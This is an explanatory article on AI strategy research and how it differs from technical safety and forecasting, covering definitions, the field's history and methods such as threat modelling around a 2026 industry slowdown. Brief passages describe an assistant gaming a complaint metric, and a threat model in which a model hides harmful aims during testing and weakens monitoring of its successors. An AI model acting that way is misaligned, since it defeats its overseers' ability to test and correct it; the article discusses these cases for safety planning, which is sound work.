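# AI strategy as research aimed at interventions, compared with technical AI safety and forecasting

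## Background: three kinds of work on advanced AI

AI strategy is research that aims to inform actions for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) go well. Its researchers ask which goals are worth pursuing, who could pursue them, and how. Two related kinds of work are technical AI safety, which studies and alters AI systems themselves, and forecasting, which estimates how likely future events are and when they will happen. Many researchers move between the three, and writers disagree about where strategy begins and ends. In business, "AI strategy" is a separate subject with its own literature, and usually means a firm's plan for adopting AI, such as which software to buy or which jobs to reorganise around it.

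### The basic terms

"Advanced AI" is a deliberately loose term. *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University (Dafoe 2018), used it for systems much more capable and more dangerous than those of 2018, without requiring that they match people at everything. What counts as advanced changes over time. A program that turns a paragraph of plain English into a working phone app would have counted in 2018, but it is now an ordinary product. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A dictation program that saves a typist an hour a day falls far short of that, but AI that could do the work of most typists, engineers and scientists would probably qualify. Because the definition depends on the effect on the world, a fairly unremarkable system could also qualify if enough people used it.

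Technical AI safety is scientific and engineering work on AI systems to keep them from causing large unintended harm. Its best-known part is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people intend. Suppose a shop owner tells an AI assistant to reduce the number of complaints, and the assistant makes the complaint form harder to find. The number falls, but not in the way the owner intended. Alignment researchers look for training methods that would prevent this. Other safety researchers assume that some misbehaviour will always remain, so they build monitors to catch it, much as a bank checks its own staff for fraud.

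AI governance covers the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the work of improving them. A small example is a hospital rule that a doctor must sign off on every AI diagnosis. According to Dafoe, safety deals with the technical questions of how to build AI, while governance deals with the context in which people build and use it, including whether the builders have enough time and the right incentives.

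An intervention is any action someone could take to change how advanced AI turns out. For example, a company might hold back a new model for a month so that outsiders can try to break it, or a foundation might pay those outsiders. Stein-Perlman (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, listed things AI companies can do or decline to do, including releasing a system, pursuing riskier designs and doing alignment research. On this view, a technical research programme is itself an intervention, which a strategist may recommend or advise against.

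Forecasting estimates the probability or timing of future events, ideally in a form that someone can score afterwards. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Dafoe's agenda cited a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would outdo all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two decades. It also warned against relying on these figures, because nobody had shown that the respondents' probabilities matched how often events happened, and because building AI and predicting its progress are different skills.

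### One question, three treatments

Could AI soon take over AI research, so that AI systems design their own successors with little human help?

Technical researchers study AI systems themselves, and their work produces measurements, methods or theorems. Some give current models typical research engineering tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or speeding up a training run, and compare the results with a person's. Others ask what design would stay safe if AI could do this work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was working on that question long before such systems existed. MIRI (2013), its plan for that year, directed its mathematical work at an AI that could improve itself and still keep humane values. One open problem was how such an AI could trust its successors. Suppose an AI will switch on a successor only after proving that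 whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent formal system of the usual strength cannot prove this about itself. The AI could then approve only successors that reason in a weaker system, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

Forecasters estimate how likely a development is and when it will happen. They start by turning the question into one whose answer can later be checked, such as "Will a leading AI company state, before the end of 2030, that AI systems do at least 90% of its research without human direction?" They then collect evidence. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* divides the usual methods into those that extrapolate from history, those that rely on the judgment of experts and experienced forecasters, and those that model how much computing power and money a sufficiently capable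 system would require. The founders of Forethought, a research nonprofit, wrote in early 2025 that the most likely date for mostly automated AI research was two to eight years away, but accepting that estimate does not settle what to do about it.

AI strategists work out what people should do about advanced AI, and they can start before forecasts are firm. Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, one year from now, a leading laboratory sees that a big push would bring it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in fields such as hacking, persuasion and possibly AI research itself. What advice should the laboratory get, and what should governments have prepared by then? Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposed steps to take now, such as spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that no small group could seize lasting control. It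 also recommended putting competent and accountable people in charge of AI companies and governments, and getting AI tools for collective decision-making into wide use before an intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that might follow once AI improves AI.

Strategists can support the same measure for different reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper addressed to governments, also recommends moving the supply of chips, because countries that depend wholly on Taiwan would suffer badly if tensions there worsened. A new chip factory in a democratic country might satisfy both papers. Access to the strongest AI is harder to agree on. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states limit what rogue actors can obtain, while Forethought wants many parties, inside each country and across borders, to keep access. Those aims are compatible up to a point, which a strategist would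 have to identify.

The three kinds of work inform one another. If forecasters put the chance of automated research before 2050 at 1%, moving chip factories because of it would be a poor use of effort. If safety researchers showed that a monitor reliably catches sabotage by an AI doing research, the sensible policy for a company would change. *Advanced AI Governance* calls such facts "strategic parameters", meaning features of the world that determine which interventions are possible or useful, and includes both timelines and the difficulty of alignment among them.

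### How strategy became a named activity

Much of the early work came out of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. By 2013 MIRI was dividing its research into three kinds: expository research, which explained what insiders already knew; strategic research, on how technologies would develop and which interventions available at the time looked most promising; and technical research, which it called "Friendly AI" research. MIRI thought good strategic research very valuable but gave it a minority of that year's budget. Few people had the knowledge to do it, and newcomers could hardly catch up because most of the existing analysis was unwritten. It was also easier to interest outsiders in mathematical work. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Mathematicians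 could find the problem interesting without sharing MIRI's worries, whereas readers of a strategic paper had to grant several contested assumptions before the argument could start.

MIRI also examined the obvious objection to this work, that even if AI was fairly likely to arrive in the second half of the century, no one could know so far in advance what to do about it. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked a researcher to build the strongest version of this objection, and *Can we know what to do about AI?* introduced the project. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) reported that a year of papers, essays and 16 expert interviews had mostly produced small changes of mind, and warned that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important question. Such an update comes from evidence twice as probable if a claim is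 true as if it is false, and would move someone from even odds to a two-in-three probability.

MIRI had meanwhile spent more than a hundred hours commenting on drafts of a book by Bostrom. Sandberg, one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the book began in 2009 as a single chapter on AI in a planned volume about threats to human survival, then outgrew that plan. It was published as *Superintelligence* (2014) and became a bestseller. It closes with a call for strategic analysis, which Bostrom thought most necessary when people are unsure about "the cardinal qualities of the central things" and not just the details.

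Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 29*, set out the reasoning of that last chapter. A discovery provides a piece of information earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. The timing hardly matters for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which better-equipped people or machines can take up later, but it matters a great deal for AI safety. Among the urgent tasks, Bostrom favoured those that look good across many scenarios and moral views and that respond well to extra effort. The two that met these criteria were strategic analysis and building a community able to act on its findings. The analysis was mainly meant to find "crucial considerations", ideas that could reverse the verdict on an important intervention. For instance, a funder might learn that a safety technique it pays for mainly helps companies release dangerous systems sooner, which would mean that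 a grant that looked helpful was doing harm.

The same notes include a dissent from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, a problem perhaps hundreds of years away on which nobody could yet make useful progress. One participant in the reading group replied that overpopulation on Mars would be obvious, whereas the moment when safety work becomes feasible might pass unnoticed or come too late. Ng's comparison also depended heavily on advanced AI being far away. Respondents to the survey Dafoe cited in 2018 put the chance of it arriving within the next decade at about one in ten.

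New organisations followed. AI Impacts started in 2014, when Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano redirected an experiment in ranking charitable causes towards AI. Its stated aim was to answer decision-relevant questions about the technology's future, and much of what it studied was material for forecasting, such as hardware trends and the opinions of AI practitioners. FHI gained a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre in 2016 and a Governance of AI Program under Allan Dafoe in 2017. Sandberg says the motive for the governance program was that even a complete technical solution to safety might not be enough, because somebody would still have to adopt it. Dafoe's agenda split the new field into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the institutions people would ideally create. It placed both AI safety and forecasting AI progress under the technical landscape.

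Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introduced job-seekers to the term "strategy". It noted that people sometimes used "AI strategy" for the study of big-picture policy questions, such as whether few or many actors should control AI and which research problems deserve priority. Its nearly complete list of places doing long-term work of this kind had eight entries, two of which were general Washington or Harvard think tanks with a new AI project.

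Organizations never came to use these labels consistently. MIRI's review lists *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model of how competing AI teams might trade safety for speed, among that year's strategic and expository work. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement lists the same paper under AI governance and the survey of expert timelines under AI safety.

The term "macrostrategy" came into use late at FHI, although Sandberg thinks the idea underlay the institute's work throughout. Bostrom defined it as the study of how present actions may connect to humanity's long-term outcomes. Sandberg defines it as the search for the crucial considerations that shape what is at stake. FHI reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. FHI's governance team left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for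 the Governance of AI. The freeze gradually weakened the rest of the institute, which closed on 16 April 2024. Forethought started a few months later and presented itself publicly in 2025 as an "AI macrostrategy" group, with FHI as one of its models. By August 2026, Forethought was advertising for researchers on its *Careers* page, where it listed interests ranging from AI-enabled coups to the terms on which people might hand decisions over to AI systems.

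### How many people do this work

An early informal guess, in 2022, put the number of people working on AI governance out of concern for the very long term at around 60. A broader estimate for the same year gave about 300 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work, from research to advocacy. By September 2025 the technical workforce had roughly doubled, to 600 people at 68 active organisations, and the non-technical workforce had grown roughly fivefold, to 500 people at 45 organisations.

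These totals are rough. They cover only organisations recognised as doing AI safety, so they miss several Chinese institutes and university researchers who never use the label. The 2025 count lists 10 people at a Berkeley centre that reports having about 18. The totals also overcount in places. They include 25 people at a Cambridge institute, although perhaps a quarter of its work concerns transformative AI. No comparable headcount exists for 2026, but AI safety research fellowship programmes expected to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people that year, about twice the 2025 workforce. Many of those graduates will not have found jobs in the field.

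The 2025 count has no separate category for strategy. It lists Forethought (eight people) and AI Impacts (three) under "research", and it counts the forecasting group Epoch AI twice, with five staff on the technical list and twenty on the non-technical one.

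## What makes research strategic

Counting strategists separately first requires a rule for deciding which research is strategic. Writers on advanced AI have offered several. Three are worth comparing because their authors also distinguished strategy from neighbouring kinds of research.

### Three definitions

Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, defines strategy most loosely, as "doing research to inform interventions to achieve a particular goal". This becomes AI strategy when it is done in the belief that AI is important and aimed at interventions that would make AI go better. The size of the question does not matter. If a campaigner wants fewer advanced chips to reach a certain army, a researcher who spends an afternoon finding out which official approves the export licences is doing strategy.

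In 2019, a group of researchers who study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, proposed a more demanding definition. They called strategy research "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". One such goal is to minimise existential risk, and AI strategy is then research on how best to reduce the part that comes from AI. Finding the official who approves licences would not qualify, because it concerns the last steps of a plan that somebody has already chosen.

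A 2022 introductory overview of AI governance defined strategy research as the search for high-level goals that, if achieved, would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI, judged over the very long term. Once strategy researchers have identified a goal, other people work out how to reach it.

Both the 2019 and 2022 definitions use the phrase "high-level goal", but in 2019 it meant the aim a strategist starts from, and in 2022 it meant what the strategist delivers. For example, the 2019 paper treated easing the race between AI developers as only a sub-goal of a strategic plan, whereas the 2022 overview treated it as a high-level goal. The two definitions also classify plans differently. A paper might advise governments to get AI companies to agree on shared safety tests first, and to turn those tests into law later. This is strategy by the 2019 definition, because making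 plans is the strategist's job, but mostly tactics by the 2022 definition, because the strategist's job ended when somebody decided that shared tests were worth having.

Other definitions are broader still. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, lists five under the heading of strategy. One describes AI strategy research as the study of how people can best get through the arrival of advanced AI, including the politics, economics, military uses, governance and ethics of that change. The review also gives an almost identical definition of the field of AI governance, so under definitions this broad, strategy and governance research cover the same subject.

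### Levels of research

The 2019 paper describes strategy as one of five classes of research. For example, suppose a city wants to reduce road deaths.

Values research is about what is worth wanting, such as how much weight a life deserves against shorter journeys. It might lead a city to set a goal of halving road deaths within ten years. Strategy research is about how best to reach that goal, such as whether to spend first on slower traffic, safer junctions or catching drunk drivers, and how much to spend on each. Tactics research is about how to carry out one part of the plan. If the city has chosen safer junctions, a tactical question is how to win over shopkeepers who expect the building work to drive away customers.

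Two further classes of research support these three levels. Informing research finds out what the world is like, for example where and when most crashes happen. Improvement research makes other research better. A statistician might develop a method for telling whether a new junction or a mild winter reduced the number of crashes.

In the scheme's AI example, a strategic plan might include reducing competition around human-level AI, and a tactical question would be how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments. Each level depends on the one above. People who skip strategy still act on some theory of what works, but they leave it unstated, so nobody checks it. One such theory, an example from the 2019 paper, is that when something seems important, one should persuade influential people of it. The paper also argues that strategy helps people interpret new facts. Someone who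 hears of a better method for writing genes, but doesn't know how gene writing affects the larger risk, cannot tell what to do with the news.

There is no sharp line between strategy and tactics, and one project can belong to several classes. For example, research on how to write a prudent national AI policy may settle a tactical question about that policy and also show strategists how much they can expect from governments.

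The 2022 overview arranged the work as a pipeline that continues well past research. Suppose strategy researchers conclude that governments need to notice dangerous AI systems before companies release them. Tactics researchers might then plan a monitoring office. Policy developers would decide which department should house it and draft the exact request. Advocates would work out who should put the request to which minister and when, and civil servants would run the office. The later stages matter because a small loophole can make a regulation useless. Knowledge also travels back up the pipeline. If an advocate learns that no minister will accept a new office, the tactics researchers have a reason to look for another plan. The pipeline has no separate stage for values research because the overview covers work by people who already care about the very long term.

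The overview divided strategy research into targeted and exploratory work. In targeted work, a researcher answers one question to help answer another that is already known to be important. To judge when transformative AI will arrive, for instance, someone might estimate how much computing power the human brain uses. In exploratory work, a researcher expects an answer to be useful without knowing exactly where. Studying China's industrial policy would probably help with many strategic questions, but the researcher could not list them in advance.

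Whether a question is exploratory is separate from how broad it is, though people easily confuse the two. A researcher could ask how the performance of deep learning models in general changes with their size solely to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, which would make the work targeted despite the broad question. Research on a narrow question, such as how one Chinese province pays for its chip factories, can still be exploratory. The overview recommended narrow questions, especially to junior researchers, because they are easier to answer. That advice is in some tension with the 2019 requirement that strategy research be high-level. The answer to a narrow question can greatly affect what people should do, and it is unclear whether "high-level" refers to the question or its consequences.

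### Where forecasting belongs

Stein-Perlman's definition of strategy includes forecasting and the research side of governance, as he noted in a footnote. The 2022 overview likewise listed forecasts of transformative AI under strategy, because when such AI arrives affects which goals are worth pursuing. Slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising if it is close, and the whole subject probably deserves less attention if it is very far away.

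The five-class scheme counts work on timelines as informing research. A strategist dividing money between several risks needs to know when each might arrive, but those dates are an input to the plan. The 2019 paper softens this classification considerably because it distinguishes a narrow sense of strategy research from a broad one. The narrow sense covers only the construction of strategy. The broad sense, which the paper favors, also includes the informing and improvement research that a strategist does along the way. In this sense, a strategist who estimates a date for her own plan is doing strategy research, but an economist who publishes the same estimate out of curiosity is not. The choice of definition affects budgets, because the paper recommends more money for strategy research than for other research on existential risk. A donor who agreed would have a reason to fund timelines work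 only if strategy research is defined broadly.

Careers advice tends to put forecasting and strategy together. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* includes a branch called "forecasting and measurement", with Epoch AI as its example. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* gives *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI development could go, as an example, and says that this kind of work has no single agreed name. *What is AI safety?*, a short introduction for beginners, has one entry for "AI strategy and forecasting", which covers modelling both the likely course of AI and what people could do to improve it. Modelling what people could do goes beyond forecasting in the ordinary sense.

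### Five cases

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to actual work. The 2022 overview classifies all the cases below except the market. The other verdicts come from applying each definition.

| Case | Research to inform interventions (2023) | Five-class scheme (2019) | Pipeline (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the brain's computing power | Strategy | Informing research | Strategy, targeted |
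| Scaling-law paper | Not strategy for its authors | Informing research | Strategy |
| Map of the chip supply chain | Strategy | Informing research | Strategy |
| Windfall Clause | Strategy | Tactics | Tactics |
| Market on a benchmark score | Depends on who asks, and why | Informing research | Strategy, if it bears on timelines |

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how much computing power would be enough to perform any mental task that the human brain performs. The method he relied on most starts with the brain's roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between its cells. He found it most plausible that a cell fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. After consulting more than 30 experts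 and considering three other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, about ten times what a $10,000 graphics chip could do in 2020.

This arithmetic doesn't concern a law, a grant or any other intervention, so the five-class scheme classes it as informing research. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted the estimate to help it work out when AI systems would be able to do what people can do. A colleague of Carlsmith's was using the estimate to work out when it would become feasible to train such systems, which is a separate and harder matter than having a computer that can run them. The estimate was therefore several steps removed from any grant, though someone had worked out what those steps were.

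*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a different purpose, which was to measure how a language model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, falls as the model grows. Doubling the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, cut the loss by about 5%. The pattern was so regular that a company could calculate how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. By the paper's equations, a company with a thousand times more computing power should make its model about 155 times as large and train it on only about 6.5 times as much text. Later researchers revised those proportions.

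The scaling-law paper was meant to inform decisions about how to get a better language model for the money. Its stated aims don't include making AI go better for the world. Kaplan and colleagues were therefore not doing AI strategy by Stein-Perlman's definition, although a strategist who used their curves to estimate timelines would be. The pipeline still puts the paper under strategy, which suggests that it sorts papers by what readers could do with them. Dario Amodei influenced both this paper and Carlsmith's investigation. He gave guidance on the paper while at OpenAI, and arguments he suggested as an adviser to Open Philanthropy led to the investigation.

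The map of the chip supply chain comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Khan (2021) went through the components of the chain and identified where the United States and its allies have the most leverage. A companion brief recommended how the United States should keep that leverage and use it well. Although the recommendations are in a separate document, Khan chose what to map with their intended use in mind, showing where a government could apply pressure. A phone maker's map of the same industry would show the cheapest and most reliable suppliers. The 2022 overview classified most of CSET's output as tactics or policy work, but singled out its supply-chain mapping as strategy.

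All three definitions allow for the Windfall Clause, though under different names. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. Their provisional formula works like an income tax with brackets tied to the size of the world economy. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in a year when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes about $24 billion at the 1% rate and $464 billion at the 20% rate, for a total of about $488 billion.

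The pipeline's author classed this as tactics, a plan that serves the two high-level goals of less racing between AI developers and less economic inequality. But O'Keefe and colleagues gave four main motives: protecting people who lose their jobs, reducing inequality, keeping society stable and strengthening the norm of developing AI for the common good. Racing was not one of them, and they brought up international competition only when explaining why a clause might work better than a tax. They acknowledged that a tax might be better overall, but saw an advantage in the clause because it requires convincing only individual companies, whereas tax reform requires a political majority. Comparing two interventions in this way is a strategist's work under the 2019 definition, even in a tactics paper.

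A prediction market has no single author whose purpose could determine whether its forecasts count as strategy. Suppose traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if any AI system scores above 90% on a certain benchmark, or standard test, by the end of next year. If the contract sells for 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70%. *Advanced AI Governance* includes predictions from such platforms among its lines of evidence on timelines. But the traders may only want to make money, and the company that runs the market wants customers. A foundation might have asked for the question to help it decide whether to open a training programme this year. Under Stein-Perlman's definition, the foundation is doing strategy and the traders are not, even though they are using the same price.

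### Whether the definition excludes anything

Any research might inform some intervention, so a definition of AI strategy that rests on informing interventions may exclude nothing. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, depended on neuroscientists' findings about how often brain cells fire. His estimate informed an investigation of timelines that was meant to help a funder, but it would be odd to conclude that the neuroscientists were doing AI strategy.

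Some of the literature invites the objection by setting broad boundaries. *Advanced AI Governance* includes any research that helps answer part of the question of how to govern AI, whatever its original purpose, so it covers histories of how governments handled quite different technologies. That is sensible for a reading list, but as a definition of the field it would count work on the history of railways as AI strategy. Stein-Perlman accepted that exploratory strategy might include decision theory and anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist.

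One reply is that Stein-Perlman's definition requires people to do the research in order to inform interventions. This excludes the neuroscientists' work, because they wanted to understand the brain. A report that nobody reads still counts, as it should, because a strategy that fails is still a strategy. But purposes are often mixed, and they are easy to claim. A mathematician who would have studied the same theorem anyway can add a sentence about AI to a grant application. Stein-Perlman also accepted research into important-seeming aspects of the world by people with no specific goal, actor or intervention in mind. The objection still largely applies to such work, because almost any topic can seem important to somebody.

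Actual use is easier to check than purpose. According to 80,000 Hours, AI policy was a niche topic when CSET began work in 2019 on export controls, data protection and cybersecurity. When AI development sped up, the government needed expertise, and CSET researchers testified to Congress about how useful controls on hardware exports might be. If use were the criterion, a CSET paper could have become strategy years after it was written, with no change to its text. The criterion would also include the neuroscientists again and exclude the unread report. Use is good evidence of whether research was worth doing, but it comes too late to help a researcher choose what kind of work to do next.

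A stricter criterion would require the researcher to name a decision-maker. New researchers often spend months on a long paper about an important topic and then find that nobody in particular needs it. The forecaster Eli Lifland, commenting on a draft of *Framing AI strategy*, recommended picking one person whose actions the research should inform. This makes the goal more concrete, and helping one person is often a good proxy for helping many. The researcher can also ask that person whether the work was informative and revise it.

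Stein-Perlman agreed for people who make the best possible use of what they know, but he had two reservations about everyone else. The first was that most people will predictably act less well than their information allows, so a researcher should try to improve their actions by more than informing them. A minister may fully understand that a bill has a loophole and vote for it anyway because the party demands it. Another report on the loophole would achieve little, but a fix that lets the party save face might work. The second was that people often misjudge what they most need to learn. A head of security at an AI company may ask for research on stolen passwords when the greater danger is an employee who copies the company's best model. A researcher who relied only on that person's feedback would not find out that they were studying the wrong problem.

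Whether research has a named decision-maker is a poor test of whether it counts as strategy. Kaplan and colleagues' paper would wrongly pass, since they could have named the person in charge of OpenAI's next training run, who would have found it extremely useful. Macrostrategy would often fail, since 80,000 Hours describes it as usually several steps away from anything a policymaker could act on. Lifland offered his advice as a way of doing strategy well, and it works better for that purpose.

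A more workable rule keeps Stein-Perlman's purpose but adds a requirement that other people can check, which is that the researcher should be able to say which decision the answer bears on and how a different answer would change it. The decision must also be about making AI go better, which rules out the scaling-law paper as written. Carlsmith's estimate qualifies, however many steps separate it from a grant. The benchmark market qualifies for a foundation that has decided to open its training programme only if the price passes 60 cents, but not for anyone else who looks at the price. Exploratory work is harder to classify, because someone who starts reading about China's industrial policy cannot yet name a decision and may be doing the same work as any other student of China. If that reading later leads to a question such as whether export controls would speed up China's own chip industry,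 the researcher can say which decision depends on the answer, and from then on the work is strategy by any of the broader definitions.

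## How strategy research is done and what it produces

Strategy researchers have no standard procedure comparable to a clinical trial in medicine. They use a range of techniques, and most projects combine several. A possible agreement between AI companies to slow down can illustrate all of these techniques.

The idea became an active proposal in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). These endorsements weren't binding, so a strategist would still have to work out which agreement, if any, was worth having and how to reach it.

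### Untangling the question

"Should AI companies slow down?" is too vague to research. In 2017 a manager at the Future of Humanity Institute used the name "disentanglement" for taking a subject whose concepts, questions and methods are still undefined and breaking it into pieces that other researchers can study. The manager thought a shortage of this work was holding up the whole field. The manager considered Bostrom excellent at it but could not explain how he did it, and the only advice for people who wondered whether they had the talent was to pick a messy problem and try.

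One result of strategy research is the distinction between limiting how fast AI improves and limiting how far it goes. "Slowing down" can refer to either, so two people who both say they support it may want quite different rules. Amodei wants a limit on speed. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published a second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Companies could eventually build a system of any ability if there were only a speed limit, and they could race each other to the ceiling if there were only a ceiling.

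Another part of the question is who should decide how fast AI develops. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone can believe without contradiction that AI should develop more slowly and that the people who sell it should not set the pace.

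Who takes part also matters. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. After this sorting, a researcher might be left with a question like "If the leading American companies agreed not to train larger models until their current ones had passed shared safety tests, how long could they wait before a Chinese company caught up?" Researchers can answer that at least roughly, but it leaves out Karpf's objection, so somebody has to keep a list of what the narrower question omits.

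### Threat modelling

A threat model explains how a particular harm would come about, so that people can find points where someone could prevent it. Stein-Perlman recommends keeping the features that matter for strategy without modeling how the rest works. For example, a strategist may need to know that an AI system could hide its aims during testing, but can usually ignore which detail of its training made it do so. Technical researchers supply much of the material for threat models.

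One threat model for the slowdown starts from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the acceleration came from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rest of the threat model is conjecture. In this scenario, new models arrive faster than safety staff can test them, and a model with undetected harmful aims starts working on the company's own research. It weakens the monitoring of its successors, and by the time anyone notices, people can no longer correct the systems they rely on.

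A slowdown would affect this chain by giving the testers more time. That helps only if the company uses the time for testing and the tests can find the harmful aims. If no existing test can find them, six more months of the same tests would achieve little, and a funder might do better to pay for research on new tests.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several deals between governments that Amodei thought possible. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get America and its adversaries to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that develops improved versions of itself. Only the speed limit would affect the chain described above. A test before release would come too late for a model that does damage inside the company that built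 it. In November, Amodei proposed that companies assess the risks before they train a model and again before they use it internally, which would partly close that gap.

### Working back from success

A researcher can also start with a future in which advanced AI has gone well and look for ways to bring it about. Strategists call such an account a theory of victory. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published a long one called *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its members think people cannot prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it until the world is ready.

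The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the Plan A scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario is meant to set a minimum standard. When a politician promises to ban data centres, or to scrap safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask whether the politician has any idea where that policy would lead, and whether the outcome would be as good as Plan A's.

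A detailed story in which AI goes well does not show which details were responsible. Stein-Perlman therefore looks for conditions that are necessary or sufficient for success, and finds that they are sometimes not the obvious ones. For example, if winning a race between AI companies would be bad even for the winner, a company that understood this would have no reason to race, and success might depend mostly on what its leaders believe about the danger. People commonly assume instead that AI companies will naturally race, so something has to restrain them.

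An example with invented numbers shows how far this argument holds. Two equally matched companies compete for a prize worth 1. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning. A company that races against a careful rival is sure to come first. But if either company races, there is some risk of a disaster, in which neither gets the prize and each loses 4. The table gives the average result for one company, depending on how large it thinks the risk is.

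| What the companies do | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This company races, its rival is careful | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| This company is careful, its rival races | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.40 |

At 5%, racing is better for each company whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.275 each, although they would get 0.50 each if both were careful. They need an enforceable agreement. At 20%, a company does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but it still does better by racing if it expects the rival to race (−0.40 against −0.80), because holding back would forfeit the prize without removing the danger. Convincing both companies of the risk therefore removes the temptation to race first, but each may still race out of fear that the other will. Being able to see what the other was doing would then help a great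 deal.

### Choosing intermediate goals

Letting companies see what their rivals are doing is an intermediate goal, a specific aim that people pursue because it serves the final goal of making AI go better. The final goal is too broad to act on directly, but people can work on getting independent evaluators into every leading company. Amodei proposed giving these evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, with the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

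A joint standards body is another candidate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set one up (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They would model it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police their own industry. It could give the companies a regular way to compare safety tests and perhaps to expose a member that cheated. It could also persuade legislators that the problem is under control and so delay stricter rules, which would bear out Karpf's worry.

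That uncertainty is typical. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that people in the field did not know which intermediate goals were worth funding, or even which did more good than harm. He added that if they knew more, funders could pay people to pursue those goals even if the people they paid did not care about the very long term. A strategist can make some progress by checking whether a goal would help under several threat models. For example, evaluators embedded in an AI company would be useful if the main danger is a model misbehaving inside the company or the company quietly breaking an agreement, but much less useful if it is a stolen model running on someone else's computers.

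Stein-Perlman also warns that the word "goal" makes goals sound all-or-nothing, when most can be partly achieved. An agreement that delayed four companies by six months would fall far short of a global treaty, but it might give safety staff time to finish an important set of tests.

### Listing the actions open to states and companies

A goal only helps if somebody can act on it. Strategists use the word "affordance" for an action that a particular actor could take and would be willing to if someone suggested it. They assume that companies and governments overlook many such actions. Katja Grace, commenting on a draft of Stein-Perlman's essay, guessed that people mostly notice the options they have seen others use. One of her examples was the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed in 1975 on precautions for genetic engineering. Because it happened, people in other fields can think of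 holding a similar conference.

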